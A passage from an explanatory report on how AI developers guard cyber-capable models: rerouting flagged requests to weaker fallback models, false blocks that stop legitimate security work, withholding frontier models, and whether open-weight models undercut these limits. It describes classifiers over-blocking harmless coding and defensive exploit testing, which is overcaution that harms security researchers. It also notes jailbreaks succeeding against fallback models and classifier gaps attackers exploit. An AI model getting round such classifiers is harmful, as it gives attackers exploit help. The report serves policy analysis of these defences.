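When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, Anthropic tells the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. OpenAI lets users of ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. A programmer whose harmless request is blocked by mistake still gets an answer, and an attacker gets no more than the weaker model can provide. The weaker model succeeded about a tenth as often on the Firefox exploits described earlier.

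Rerouting happens only after a classifier flags a request, so it doesn't directly protect against a jailbreak that the classifier misses. It helps mostly by making mistaken blocks less disruptive to users, so the developer can block more borderline requests and leave fewer gaps for a jailbreak to use.

The weaker fallback model also needs its own safeguards, since 91 of 0DIN's known jailbreaks worked on Opus 4.8 and Trim's attack-testing tool ran on it. As developers replace their fallback models with better ones, rerouted attackers will get more help, although by then other tools will probably offer the same help.

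### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and it acknowledges that they create friction for harmless users. It doesn't say how much of the additional blocked activity was harmful. Since attacks are rare and security work is common, much of it was quite possibly legitimate. Fable 5's users faced similar friction when the repaired classifier raised more false alarms in routine coding.

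Defenders lose the most from access restrictions. In an example OpenAI published, a user asks for a working exploit for a publicly known flaw to check that a fix holds. The standard version of GPT-5.5 either flags the conversation or declines and offers safer checks, while the version for approved defenders writes and tests the exploit. An independent researcher who has not yet been verified has to do that work by hand or use another model. OpenAI also restricts access in countries it considers high-risk, which will exclude some honest researchers.

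Before Astra's release, OpenAI warned that its checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including long-running ones with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that people using ChatGPT or Codex might have to review a flagged action, while a task run through the API would stop. Some of these interruptions come from a separate monitor that checks for unauthorised actions by the model itself, so not all of them result from efforts to stop jailbreaks.

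These drawbacks are also a risk to safety, because customers who lose too much work may switch to a product with weaker safeguards, and defenders who can't use the best models will fix fewer flaws.

### Withholding the strongest models

A developer that doesn't trust its safeguards can withhold a model, or some of its abilities, from the public. Anthropic limited Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It then offered the advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and later through Daybreak Blue.

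In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

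Before the pause, Anthropic already had account bans, later reviews and restricted access for its strongest models, but it did not think these could make up for classifiers that weren't good enough. The pause suggests that for very capable models, other layers of defence can supplement a strong classifier but are a poor substitute for one.

Withholding a model protects against published jailbreaks better than any other layer, because outsiders can't use a jailbreak on a model they can't reach. It can still fail if someone steals the model or a partner's access. It also has the largest drawback, since the public loses the model's harmless uses. Clymer and colleagues treat restricting access to a model already on sale as an extreme response, to be used if new jailbreaks push the estimated risk towards an unacceptable level. A developer can do this quickly for a hosted model. When the US government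 restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic cut off access within about five hours.

### Whether open-weight models make these limits pointless

One objection to all these restrictions is that open-weight models will soon be able to do the same things, and anyone will be able to run them without these layers. On this view, the restrictions inconvenience honest customers for a few months and change little in the end.

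This is already partly true for easier work. Anthropic found that the open-weight model Kimi K2.7 could match what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report. But its successor, Kimi K3, fell far short of the most capable models on the Chrome tasks in the government tests described earlier. As of July, the limits on closed models were still keeping attackers from capabilities they couldn't get by downloading an open-weight model.

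The usual reply is that even a temporary delay is valuable, because defenders can use it to fix flaws. OpenAI made this argument for GPT-5.6, which in its tests was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks. OpenAI warned that this opportunity may shrink as models get better at attacking. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues on broader grounds for slowing AI development without stopping it, partly because a halt could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

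The value of a delay depends on how fast defenders fix flaws. Fixing 15 per cent of the remaining serious flaws each month would leave about 38 per cent after six months, while fixing 3 per cent a month would leave 83 per cent. New software also brings new flaws, and a fix protects only those who install it. If attackers use AI to work out flaws from the updates that fix them, as Google has warned, finding flaws faster could expose organisations that are slow to update to more attacks.

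The reply is therefore convincing only if defenders get access to the withheld abilities and have the staff to act on what they find. A six-month lead helps much less if maintainers of widely used software spend most of it waiting for approval.
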